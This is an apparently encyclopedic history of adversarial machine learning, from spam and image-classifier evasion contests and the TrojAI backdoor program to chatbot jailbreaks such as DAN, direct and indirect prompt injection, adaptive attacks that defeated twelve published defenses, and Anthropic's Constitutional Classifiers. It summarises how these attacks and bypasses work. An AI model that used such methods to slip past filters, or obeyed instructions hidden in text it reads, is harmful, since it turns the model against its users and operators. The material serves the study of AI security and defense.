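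The newcomers brought public datasets, shared code and a habit of comparing results on the same test, while security researchers brought threat models and the expectation that an attacker will study a defense before attacking it. The division was never complete, since the Cagliari and Tübingen researchers had already treated attacks as optimization problems. David Wagner worked in both periods. He showed how to evade an intrusion detector in 2002, and fifteen years later he and his student Nicholas Carlini were breaking defenses for image classifiers. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues wrote a guide to evaluating defenses that drew on both lines of research and credited both Biggio's and Szegedy's groups for adversarial examples. They posted its source text online so that other researchers could help revise it.

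A leading security conference could accept a defense that had not been tested to security researchers' standards. One example was AI-Guardian, which put a secret trigger pattern on each picture and secretly permuted the model's output labels. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* calls the defense "obviously insecure" and describes an attack that reduced its accuracy to zero. AI-Guardian's designers had not followed several of the 2019 guide's recommendations, including its advice on testing defenses that make random choices.

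### What the contests measured

Contests could test a defense against attacks that its designers had not chosen. The first large public tests of spam filters, the spam track that NIST ran at its Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) from 2005 to 2007, did not do this. The organizers fed each filter a long series of messages in order of arrival. In the basic version, they gave the filter the correct answer as soon as it had scored each message, as if its user checked all mail promptly and never made a mistake. Later versions delayed some answers or supplied fewer of them.

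This let researchers compare filters on the same mail, which had been difficult because most people's mail is private. But the spammers had written their messages before the test began, so they could not respond to the filters being tested. A high score therefore showed that a filter learned quickly from feedback, but it was weak evidence of how the filter would perform once spammers began testing messages against it.

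Google researchers ran a contest between attackers and defenders at NIPS in 2017. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues explained in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) that a defense's designer may not have thought of the attack that would defeat it. A contest gives independent teams a reason to find that attack, although it proves less than a mathematical guarantee would.

Teams submitted programs, and the organizers ran every attack against every defense on 5,000 secret photographs. For each batch of 100 images, they randomly chose a perturbation budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 brightness steps. A program had 500 seconds to process the batch. Attackers could not query the other teams' defenses, so they had to build examples on their own models and hope the examples would also fool those defenses. The final round had 107 defenses, 91 attacks meant to cause any wrong answer and 65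 meant to cause a particular one.

The organizers ranked defenses by their average accuracy over all the attacks. Afterward they also computed each defense's accuracy under the single attack that hurt it most:

| Defense | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser, from Tsinghua University | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Random resizing | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
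| Entry with the best worst-case score | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Organizers' best baseline | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

An attacker who knew which attack worked best would use that one, so the last column is a better measure of security. By that measure, the winner did much worse than the 24th-place entry. The average also made the entries look stronger because it included attacks that aimed for a particular wrong answer, which were much weaker.

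The baseline's worst-case score was very low, probably in large part because attackers could study the model. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), which introduced the method behind the baseline, notes that the developers released the model publicly after the first round, so anyone could attack it with full knowledge of its weights.

The Tsinghua team won all three tracks. Its attack, described in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), addressed a weakness of repeated gradient steps, which can follow the quirks of one model so closely that the result fools no other. The team kept a running total g of past gradients and moved every pixel according to its sign:

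new g = μ × old g + gradient / (sum of the gradient's absolute values)

new x = x + α × sign(new g)

With μ set to 1, earlier gradients count as much as the latest one, so a direction that helps at only one step has less influence. The team also computed the gradient on eight models at once, because a change that fools all of them is more likely to fool a ninth. The attack fooled the defenses 78 percent of the time on average, compared with 35 percent for the fast gradient sign method. In the track that required particular wrong answers, the team's examples did not transfer to other models, so it attacked a few widely used public models. It still won the track with a 40 percent success rate, probably because many defenders had built on the same models.

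The winning defense was a denoiser, a network that estimated the attacker's changes and subtracted them before classification. A small error left in the picture can grow as it passes through a classifier's layers, so the team trained the denoiser to make the classifier's internal values, rather than the pixels, match those of the original picture. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) reports that the training images came from 14 kinds of attack.

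In 2018, white-box attacks, which the contest had not allowed, reduced the accuracy of both top defenses to zero. Athalye and his coauthors broke random resizing, and he and Carlini broke the denoiser. Black-box attacks also improved. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) tested a version of the momentum attack that also transformed the picture at random between steps. It succeeded 73.0 percent of the time against the contest's top defenses and baselines, compared with 66.4 percent for the winning attack.

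In 2018, Tom Brown and colleagues proposed the unrestricted adversarial examples challenge, which removed the perturbation budget. Defenders had to build a classifier that told birds from bicycles. Attackers could submit any picture, as long as human judges agreed on which of the two it showed. The classifier could decline to answer when it was unsure, but a single confident mistake would defeat it. Defenses first had to pass a warm-up against fixed attacks. This design came closer to what an attacker can do in practice, but it needed human judges and reduced image recognition to a choice between two objects.

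Attackers can alter malware only in ways that keep it working. In a 2019 contest, the security company Endgame and its partners gave entrants 50 malicious Windows programs and three published detectors to evade. The organizers ran each altered program in an isolated environment to check that it still did what the original had done. In 2020 teams could also submit detectors, which attackers could query but not inspect, and the 2021 contest added phishing pages. Successful entrants often used simple methods, such as adding harmless content or hiding the malware inside another program, which is consistent with Skylight's experience with Cylance.

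### GARD

The US government started two research programs in 2019. The first was Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage research for the Pentagon. In its announcement, DARPA (2019) said that existing defenses protected only against specific attacks chosen in advance. GARD was supposed to produce a theory of why learning systems are vulnerable, defenses against broad classes of attack, and more realistic tests. DARPA says on its program page that researchers often measured robustness in simplistic ways that might have nothing to do with security.

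Draper put the number of partners at about 15, most of them universities. Intel (2020) announced that it would lead one team with Georgia Tech under a four-year contract. The tools that GARD released in December 2021 are easier to assess than its defenses. As DARPA (2021) described them, they included:

- Armory, a testbed for running defenses against known attacks in set scenarios.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defenses that predated GARD and that IBM helped develop further.
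- APRICOT, a dataset for testing printed patches that fool object detectors.
- A set of deliberately broken defenses from Google, on which researchers could practice finding flaws.

The Pentagon requested $10 million for the program in fiscal 2024, when it was due to wind down. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), some of the tools went to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. DARPA's Matt Turek called GARD's defenses state of the art but gave no figures. Draper did not expect any defense to work forever, and hoped that shared software would let users install better ones quickly.

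Draper also justified the program by saying that in 2017 malware makers had fooled a security company's machine-learning detector and then attacked its customers. The company appears to be Cylance, but the documented attack on Cylance came from Skylight's researchers in 2019, so his example is doubtful evidence that criminals were already using such methods.

### TrojAI

The second program, Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI), looked for backdoors in finished models. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, sponsored it. TrojAI began work in 2020, and a second phase from 2022 added the removal of backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results in unusual detail.

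NIST and its partners trained large numbers of clean and backdoored models. Teams submitted programs to detect the backdoors, which NIST ran on models the teams had not seen, and a public leaderboard showed the scores. The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text, game-playing agents, malware detectors and, by 2024, language models.

Two methods did best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, usually by comparing them with those of models known to be clean or backdoored. It is fast, but it worked less well on large models. Trigger inversion searches for a small change that makes a model give the same wrong answer for many inputs. If a very small change is enough, it may be the attacker's trigger. Trigger inversion was arguably the more successful method, but it takes much more computation.

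Detectors raised many false alarms on clean models. A network that has learned to associate cows with grass may respond to a patch of grass much as a backdoored network responds to its trigger. Detectors also tended to fit the details of a particular round, and most needed a lot of reworking to handle another kind of model.

The rules for selecting test models could greatly affect the results. For a 2024 round on language models, NIST used only backdoors that worked more than 95 percent of the time, and detectors from four teams perfectly separated the backdoored models from clean ones. When the testers tried these detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the worst of the four did about as well as random guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and detectors for an earlier question-answering round lost little accuracy in a similar test. Still, the rule excluded a realistic case,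 because an unreliable backdoor can be useful to an attacker.

Reese and colleagues say that TrojAI achieved its core objectives, but that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain it is gone. They call large language models a "security crisis" because there are too many possible triggers to search. The program did not test models with more than about seven billion parameters. It also attracted fewer outside researchers than its managers had hoped, though its collections of models remain available.

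### Convenient problems

Several speakers criticized the field's habits at another Dagstuhl meeting in July 2022, which Biggio and Carlini helped organize. In the meeting's report, *Security of Machine Learning* by Biggio, Carlini and colleagues, Giovanni Apruzzese argued that reviewers trust familiar datasets and are harder on unfamiliar ones, which discourages researchers from studying more realistic systems. His main example was his own paper, which four conferences had rejected. Antonio Cinà and Maura Pintor blamed pressure to publish, and said that leading poisoning attacks relied on unrealistic assumptions or did not scale to real products. Kathrin Grosse described interviews with 15 practitioners and a survey of 139. Some had experienced poisoning or evasion, though neither seemed frequent. The practitioners' systems were often more complicated than those in research papers.

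DARPA made a similar complaint when it started a successor program, SABER, in 2025. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, said that most academic work ignored physically feasible attacks and the rest of the system around a model. SABER's testers were to attack complete ground vehicles and drones, for example by trying to lower a vehicle's average speed. DARPA had promised more realistic tests under GARD six years earlier, but that program had evidently not changed how researchers worked as much as DARPA wanted.

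Convenience influenced what researchers studied, as the critics argue. A program can check a perturbation budget instantly, whereas the unrestricted challenge needed human judges and the malware contests' organizers had to run every altered file. Leaderboards such as RobustBench reinforced the preference by ranking defenses under the same few budgets. But the winning NIPS defense looked strong because its score was an average across attacks, not because of the budgets. Under the same budgets, its accuracy was 95.3 percent on average but 11.8 percent against the worst attack. A more realistic contest could have been just as misleading if it scored defenses by their average against attackers who had never seen them.

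In his 2025 keynote, Biggio called the earlier work "toy problems with clear mathematical formulation" and said progress had still been small after more than twenty years. He considered attacks on language models more realistic but harder to evaluate, because researchers have no clear definition of a secure language model.

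## How attention moved to jailbreaks, 2017 to 2023

Even before chatbots, it was hard to define a successful attack on a language system, because changing one word of a sentence often changes its meaning, while a tiny change to an image leaves its subject the same. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) avoided this problem by adding a sentence and leaving the original text alone. They tested programs that answer questions about a paragraph from Wikipedia. Asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, one program correctly answered John Elway. After they added a sentence about the jersey number of a quarterback named Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", it answered Jeff Dean.

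Such sentences cut the average score of sixteen published programs from 75.4 to 36.4 on a 100-point scale that measures overlap with the correct answer. People's scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5, mostly because the test used the worst result from up to five sentences per question, which gave people several chances to make a mistake. With one sentence chosen at random, they scored 89.2. Jia and Liang concluded that these programs had the opposite weakness to image classifiers, which react to changes that don't matter. The reading programs could not tell a sentence that answered the question from one that only shared words with it.

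Gradients were also harder to use on text. A language model represents each token by a list of numbers, which an attacker could adjust along the gradient. But the adjusted list almost never matches a real token, and the nearest real one may be so far away that the gradient's prediction no longer holds. Trying every combination is impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different sequences of 20 tokens.

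In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) used gradients to find short phrases that caused a chosen error when added to almost any input. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For pairs where it did, adding a single word cut accuracy from 89.94 to 0.55 percent. The word "nobody" could arguably reverse a sentence's meaning, but "championship" worked about as well. The attack exploited quirks of the training data, as good word attacks on spam filters had.

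A reader can see any added or replaced word, so none of these changes was imperceptible. Some researchers allowed only synonyms, to preserve the meaning. Wallace and colleagues allowed nonsense, but *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) points out that simple rules can easily detect it.

Wallace and colleagues also found a phrase that made GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, write racist text after innocuous openings. The attacker here wanted a particular kind of output, not just a wrong label. But OpenAI had not trained GPT-2 to refuse anything, so the attack had no safeguard to overcome.

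### What refusal training added

A model trained only to predict web text will reproduce the harmful text it contains. To make ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) had people write example conversations and rank alternative answers. It trained a second model to predict the rankings, then adjusted the chat model to produce answers that the second model scored highly. OpenAI said this taught ChatGPT to "reject inappropriate requests", but warned that the model would still sometimes follow harmful instructions.

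Refusal training set rules that attackers could try to make a model break. Attacks on image classifiers try to cause errors, but someone who asks a chatbot for forbidden instructions usually wants accurate ones, and the developer considers it a mistake for the model to provide them at all.

There were early signs that such training would be hard to get right. The blog Astral Codex Ten described how the research group Redwood Research tried to train a story-writing model never to include violence. The model became reluctant to include it, but skilled prompt writers could always get around the restriction.

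### From prompt injection to "Do Anything Now"

The first attacks to attract wide attention came before ChatGPT and had little to do with refusals. In September 2022 Riley Goodside, a data scientist, showed that GPT-3, when asked to translate a text, would obey instructions in the text instead of translating them. Simon Willison, a programmer, named the attack "prompt injection" on September 12 in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company had already reported the weakness privately to OpenAI on May 3.

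Willison took the name from SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data such as a name, and a carelessly written program runs them. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, but a language model receives both as one sequence of text. Four days after naming the problem, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". He had hoped for a similar separation in language models, but by April 2023 he thought it extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, with their design at the time.

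By then the attack had reached a public product. On September 15, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work, and users quickly got it to reveal its instructions and threaten the president. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that the attack required no programming knowledge.

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*, a collection of users' successes, reports that people got past its safeguards almost immediately. Less than a week later, *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features* found that some of the methods no longer worked. According to Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies*, users in the best-known family of jailbreaks told ChatGPT to play DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a character not bound by OpenAI's rules.

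*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreaks that 803 accounts had shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites between December 2022 and December 2023. Most accounts shared only one, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. The five most effective jailbreaks succeeded 95 percent of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and one of them had been online for over 240 days. A new version of ChatGPT in November 2023 blocked most of the jailbreaks, but lightly rewording the most effective ones restored much of their success.

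A high jailbreak success rate did not always mean the model had produced something dangerous. Shen and colleagues took their forbidden topics from OpenAI's usage policy. Of these, models most often answered questions on political lobbying and legal opinions.

### Why refusals failed

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations for these failures. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests, so an attacker can write a request that makes refusal conflict with the other two goals. The second is mismatched generalization. A model learns many skills from its pretraining data, but its safety training covers far fewer situations, so it may be able to interpret a harmful request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it. This is the old problem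 of inputs unlike the training data, except that similar inputs appeared in pretraining but not in safety training.

They tested both explanations on 32 harmful requests, taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. For every request, at least one of 28 attacks got an answer from GPT-4, and at least one did from Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Together, the three best attacks succeeded on 96 percent of 317 new requests with GPT-4 and 99 percent with Claude. Two controls supported the first explanation. When the researchers changed the wording so that it no longer pressed GPT-4 to comply, success fell from 22 to 6 percent for one attack and from 25 percent to zero for another, though these drops amount to only five and eight answers out of 32.

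Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, and even a harmless request framed the same way, but other kinds of attack still worked on it. Similarly, training the detector PDFrate on simulated attacks had protected it only against attacks like those simulated.

Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not solve either problem. Some attacks failed on GPT-3.5 only because it could not decode the disguised request, but they worked on GPT-4, which could. They concluded that a safeguard has to be as capable as the model it protects, since a weaker filter may miss requests that the model can decode.

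Researchers still use these explanations, but mainly as hypotheses. Wei and colleagues could not inspect how the companies trained their models and called their confirmation indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the causes as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses mismatched generalization to explain why attacks that fail alone can work in combination.

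### Automatic attacks

People had written nearly all of the jailbreaks by hand. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) asked whether chat models could also resist inputs found by computer search. The first results suggested that they could. The better of two existing text attacks made GPT-2 produce a chosen toxic phrase 84 percent of the time but succeeded only 8 percent of the time against Vicuna, an open chat model with some safety training.

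To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks on it were weak, researchers built a set of test problems on GPT-2 that they had already solved by brute force. The better attack solved only 11.1 percent of them, and only 30.6 percent when it could change ten times as many tokens. Its failure against Vicuna was therefore poor evidence that Vicuna was robust. The researchers then attacked four models that accept images as well as text, where ordinary gradient methods work, and succeeded every time. They conjectured that better text attacks would also succeed.

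A month later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) confirmed the conjecture with an automated attack that was built on open models and also worked on commercial ones. The attack got past GPT-3.5's refusals on 86.6 percent of 388 harmful requests, GPT-4's on 46.9 percent, and Claude 2's on 2.1 percent, counting a request as a success if any of several attack texts worked. Without an attack, the figures were 1.8, 8.0 and zero percent.

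The high figure for GPT-3.5 may be partly due to the choice of open models. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, and attacks often transfer well between a model and its imitation. The low figure for Claude 2 may partly reflect a separate filter in its chat interface. Zou and colleagues thought such a filter would give little lasting protection, since similar detectors for altered images had all failed.

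They also suggested that nobody had done this sooner because earlier researchers mostly attacked text classifiers, and showing that a classifier mislabels gibberish proves very little. But an attacker who uses gibberish to get a chatbot to answer a harmful request has succeeded.

### Instructions from a third party

In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, but Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* that the user may be the victim once a chatbot can search the web or read email. They showed that instructions in a web page, even ones the user could not see, could control Microsoft's Bing Chat when it read the page. They called this indirect prompt injection and compared letting a model process untrusted text to running a stranger's program on a computer.

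In 2023, Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect prompt injection on Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications built on GPT-4. The demonstrations showed that the attack was possible, but not how often it would work. The researchers were more worried by how little the attacker needed. Unlike a backdoor, indirect prompt injection requires no control over a model's training, only text that the model will read.

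### The contests of 2023

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a prompt injection contest in which more than 2,800 people submitted over 600,000 prompts against three models. Each of the ten challenges gave the model an ordinary task, such as translation, and contestants had to make it print a fixed phrase or reveal a hidden key instead. A program could check the result, and nobody had to generate anything harmful. Contestants solved nine of the ten challenges within days, although the organizers had believed their setups were robust. Nobody solved the remaining challenge, which accepted only emojis.

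Contestants succeeded with 7.7 percent of the prompts they tried in the practice area and 83.2 percent of those they entered for a score. Neither figure measures a typical attacker's odds, because contestants tested many prompts that failed and then entered the ones that had worked. Their quick success against nine setups is better evidence of weakness. *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) used an online game to collect another 126,000 attacks, along with 46,000 defenses that players had written against them.

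In August the hacker conference DEF CON held a broader contest in red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Mislove (2023) called it the first public event of its kind in a White House post, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tested eight models from leading companies in 17,469 conversations, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* and *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*. The 21 challenges covered bias and other harms as well as security flaws (Business Wire, *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*). CyberScoop judged that the event exposed wide gaps in the models' safety systems. A large and varied crowd can find problems that a company's testers would miss, but judging whether an answer contains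 bias or misinformation is harder than checking it for a fixed phrase.

### A new field or evasion again

The new attacks differ from evasion of image classifiers in several ways:

| | Image evasion | Jailbreak | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A wrong label | An answer the model was trained to refuse | Obedience to the attacker instead of the user or operator |
| Usual access | Often the whole model, in research | A chat window | A page, email or file the model will read |
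| Allowed changes | Usually within a small budget | Any text | Any text, though it may have to escape the user's notice |
| Success | The label is wrong | The answer fulfills the forbidden request | The model does what the attacker wanted |

Wei and colleagues point out that jailbreaks draw out abilities the model has, whereas adversarial examples cause errors. This is the best reason to call jailbreaks new. A jailbreak's success is also harder to measure. For an adversarial example, a program can compare two labels, but for a jailbreak someone has to decide whether the answer helps with a forbidden request. Wei and colleagues counted any answer on the topic as a success, without checking its accuracy.

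Zou and colleagues argue that the threat model is clearer for chatbots, because no change to the wording should make a harmful answer acceptable. This holds if the answer still fulfills the original request. But an attacker who rewrites a request for burglary instructions as a request for a crime story may get a story that no policy forbids, and a careless judge could count that story as a successful jailbreak.

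Jailbreaking resembles spam more closely than it resembles attacks on image classifiers. Like a jailbreaker, a spammer wanted a particular result, delivery, and could change a message in any way that kept the sales pitch. Jailbreaking is evasion in this older sense, except that the attacker tries to get past a model's refusal instead of a spam filter. Many image researchers treated a small perturbation budget as part of the definition of an attack, but neither spam nor jailbreaking has that limit.

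Prompt injection fits less well into this history. Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) traced it to a familiar software flaw, in which a program treats a user's data as instructions. In an interview with RedMonk, an analyst firm, Willison said people often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. A jailbreak makes a model say something it shouldn't, while an injection can make it leak private data or misuse its tools. Making a model better at refusing harmful requests would not necessarily prevent an injection, because the injected request, such as forwarding an email, may be harmless when it comes from the user.

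## Testing the defenses of chat models and agents, 2024 to 2026

By 2020, researchers who proposed a defense for image classifiers were expected to test it with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense. Researchers working on language models mostly went back to easier tests. Many tried their defenses only on a fixed collection of old jailbreaks, or ran a general attack program without adjusting it to the defense. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) judged this testing to be worse than the testing of image defenses a decade earlier.

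The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve defenses. Most of their designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

| Defense | How it works | Success of the best adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
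| RPO | Adds an instruction optimized against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Retrains the model's internal representations to disrupt harmful answers | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Gives agents similar training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate classifier to look for attacks | Over 90% |
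| PIGuard | Uses a separate classifier to look for attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether suspect text distracts another model from a secret task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and compares its actions | 95% |

The attacks all repeated the same loop of proposing prompts, scoring the results, and using the best prompts to write the next batch. In one version, a language model rewrote the most successful prompts. In another, reinforcement learning trained a model to write better ones. Attacks guided by gradients were the least reliable. The 2023 attack by Zou and colleagues, for example, needs about 256,000 queries to find a 20-token suffix.

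Some of the failures closely resemble those of image defenses. MetaSecAlign had held a fixed set of attacks to a 2 percent success rate, much as networks trained on one-step attacks had resisted only those attacks. MELON relied partly on keeping the request for its second run secret from the attacker. This secrecy gave little protection, since the search succeeded 76 percent of the time when the attacker didn't know the request and 95 percent when the attacker did.

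The percentages come from different tests, so they do not show which defense is best. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attacks a great deal of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defense could be beaten, however much computation it took. They still considered filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

More than 500 people joined a contest that Nasr and colleagues ran to attack some of the same defenses. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. On a selected set of scenarios, the contestants as a group succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69 percent. A defense that survives an automated test may therefore still fail against people. With images, by contrast, a short program finds adversarial examples far better than a person can.

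### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are also filters, but the company paid outsiders to attack them and published what the filters cost to run. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, set out to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They built the filters in four steps:

1. Write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.
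2. Have a language model without safety training write requests and answers of each kind.
3. Translate, paraphrase and disguise these examples in the style of known jailbreaks, and have a model write further attacks.
4. Train one classifier on requests and another on answers, adding ordinary harmless queries to reduce false positives.

The second classifier scores an answer as the model writes it and can stop the model partway through. Developers can cover a new danger by editing the constitution and generating new examples.

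Sharma and colleagues aimed to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. They reasoned that an amateur would need reliable help with many steps to make a weapon. Their simplified model gave the attacker a 60 percent chance of a detailed answer at each step, a figure based on their most successful tester. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting a detailed answer at every step of a ten-step process is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent.

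That calculation favors the defense, because an attacker who fails at one step can try another jailbreak. Willison was disappointed that the company's challenge counted only universal jailbreaks, since a jailbreak that got the model to answer only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap.

In its first test, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions in even half the detail an unguarded model gave. The best reports mostly exploited the automated grader, for example with very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected points.

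This prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, too much for use in a product. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a later, much more practical version cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent. It increased computation by 23.7 percent and refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, a difference in refusals that was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The 3,000 hours of attacks tested the prototype, not this later version.

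In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Four of them got answers to all eight, all in the last two days. One used a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic judged another's method to be borderline universal. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

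Anthropic pointed out that the challenge was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, and because the company left the classifiers unchanged all week. Both points are fair, though a real attacker can take longer than a week.

### Cheaper filters

Later tests showed that an attacker could get past two separate classifiers by disguising an answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that checked it without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange" classifier that reads the question and answer together. This was harder to fool but took 50 percent more compute to run.

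To reduce computation, they first had a small classifier screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. They then replaced the small classifier with a linear probe.

Like the four-word spam filter, the probe computes its score as a weighted sum, but it uses the chat model's internal values instead of words. The chat model already computes those values, so the probe adds almost no computation. In one example, a probe took about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate model. Averaging the score over neighboring tokens keeps one odd value from causing a false alarm. The probe sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to the larger classifier, and the final decision combines both scores.

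Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each version. They counted a break as serious if a single method got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Cost relative to separate classifiers | Serious breaks | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
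| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings are large and easy to measure, but the evidence of greater security rests on very few breaks. The 198,000 attempts produced only one serious break, compared with about four expected at the rate for separate classifiers and about two at the rate for the two-classifier version. This is encouraging, but luck could explain much of the difference. The questions and rewards also changed between some of the tests.

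No participant found a universal jailbreak for the last two systems. Experts outside the paid program found universal jailbreaks for the version with a small and a large classifier, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Disguises that get past a model's defenses also make its answers worse. On a set of difficult science questions, one attack lowered the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent, and another lowered it to 49 percent. Cunningham and colleagues worried about this gap because it suggested that someone might find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

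### Hours of expert time

The UK AI Security Institute, a government laboratory, has measured how long it takes an attacker to get past such filters. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes stress tests of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert found a universal jailbreak for requests related to biological weapons in both systems, but it took 10 minutes for the first and more than 7 hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

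The comparison covers only two systems. The first was broken through a publicly known weakness and the second required a new method, so part of the improvement may come from fixing known weaknesses. Fixing them still forces attackers to do original work, and the institute expected a novice to need far longer than its expert.

The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, but protection varies greatly by subject. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* reports that a jailbreak took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. It also reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Users of open-weight models can switch off a separate filter and cheaply train away refusals.

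More capable models were not reliably safer. When the institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public contest, the scores explained less than 10 percent of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute attributed the differences mainly to how much work companies put into their defenses.

An attacker's total effort depends on both how long the first break takes and whether it can be reused. A spammer who hired people to solve CAPTCHAs had to pay for every answer, whereas someone who finds a universal jailbreak can use it repeatedly and share it. A jailbreak that takes seven hours to find can work for months, so how much the delay helps depends on how quickly the developer notices the jailbreak and blocks it.

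### Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic had to repair its safeguards under considerable pressure. It had released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 with classifiers meant to block dangerous cybersecurity work. Such work is harder to block than weapons recipes because defenders and attackers often make the same requests. For example, a programmer may want to find a flaw to fix it. Anthropic therefore added what it called a safety margin, setting the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless.

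Anthropic said that its staff, the UK institute and other outside testers had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Soon after the release, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model, but Anthropic disputed the claim, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

Researchers at Amazon then reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded on June 12 with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

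Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass exposed no special danger, because every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. The company still trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

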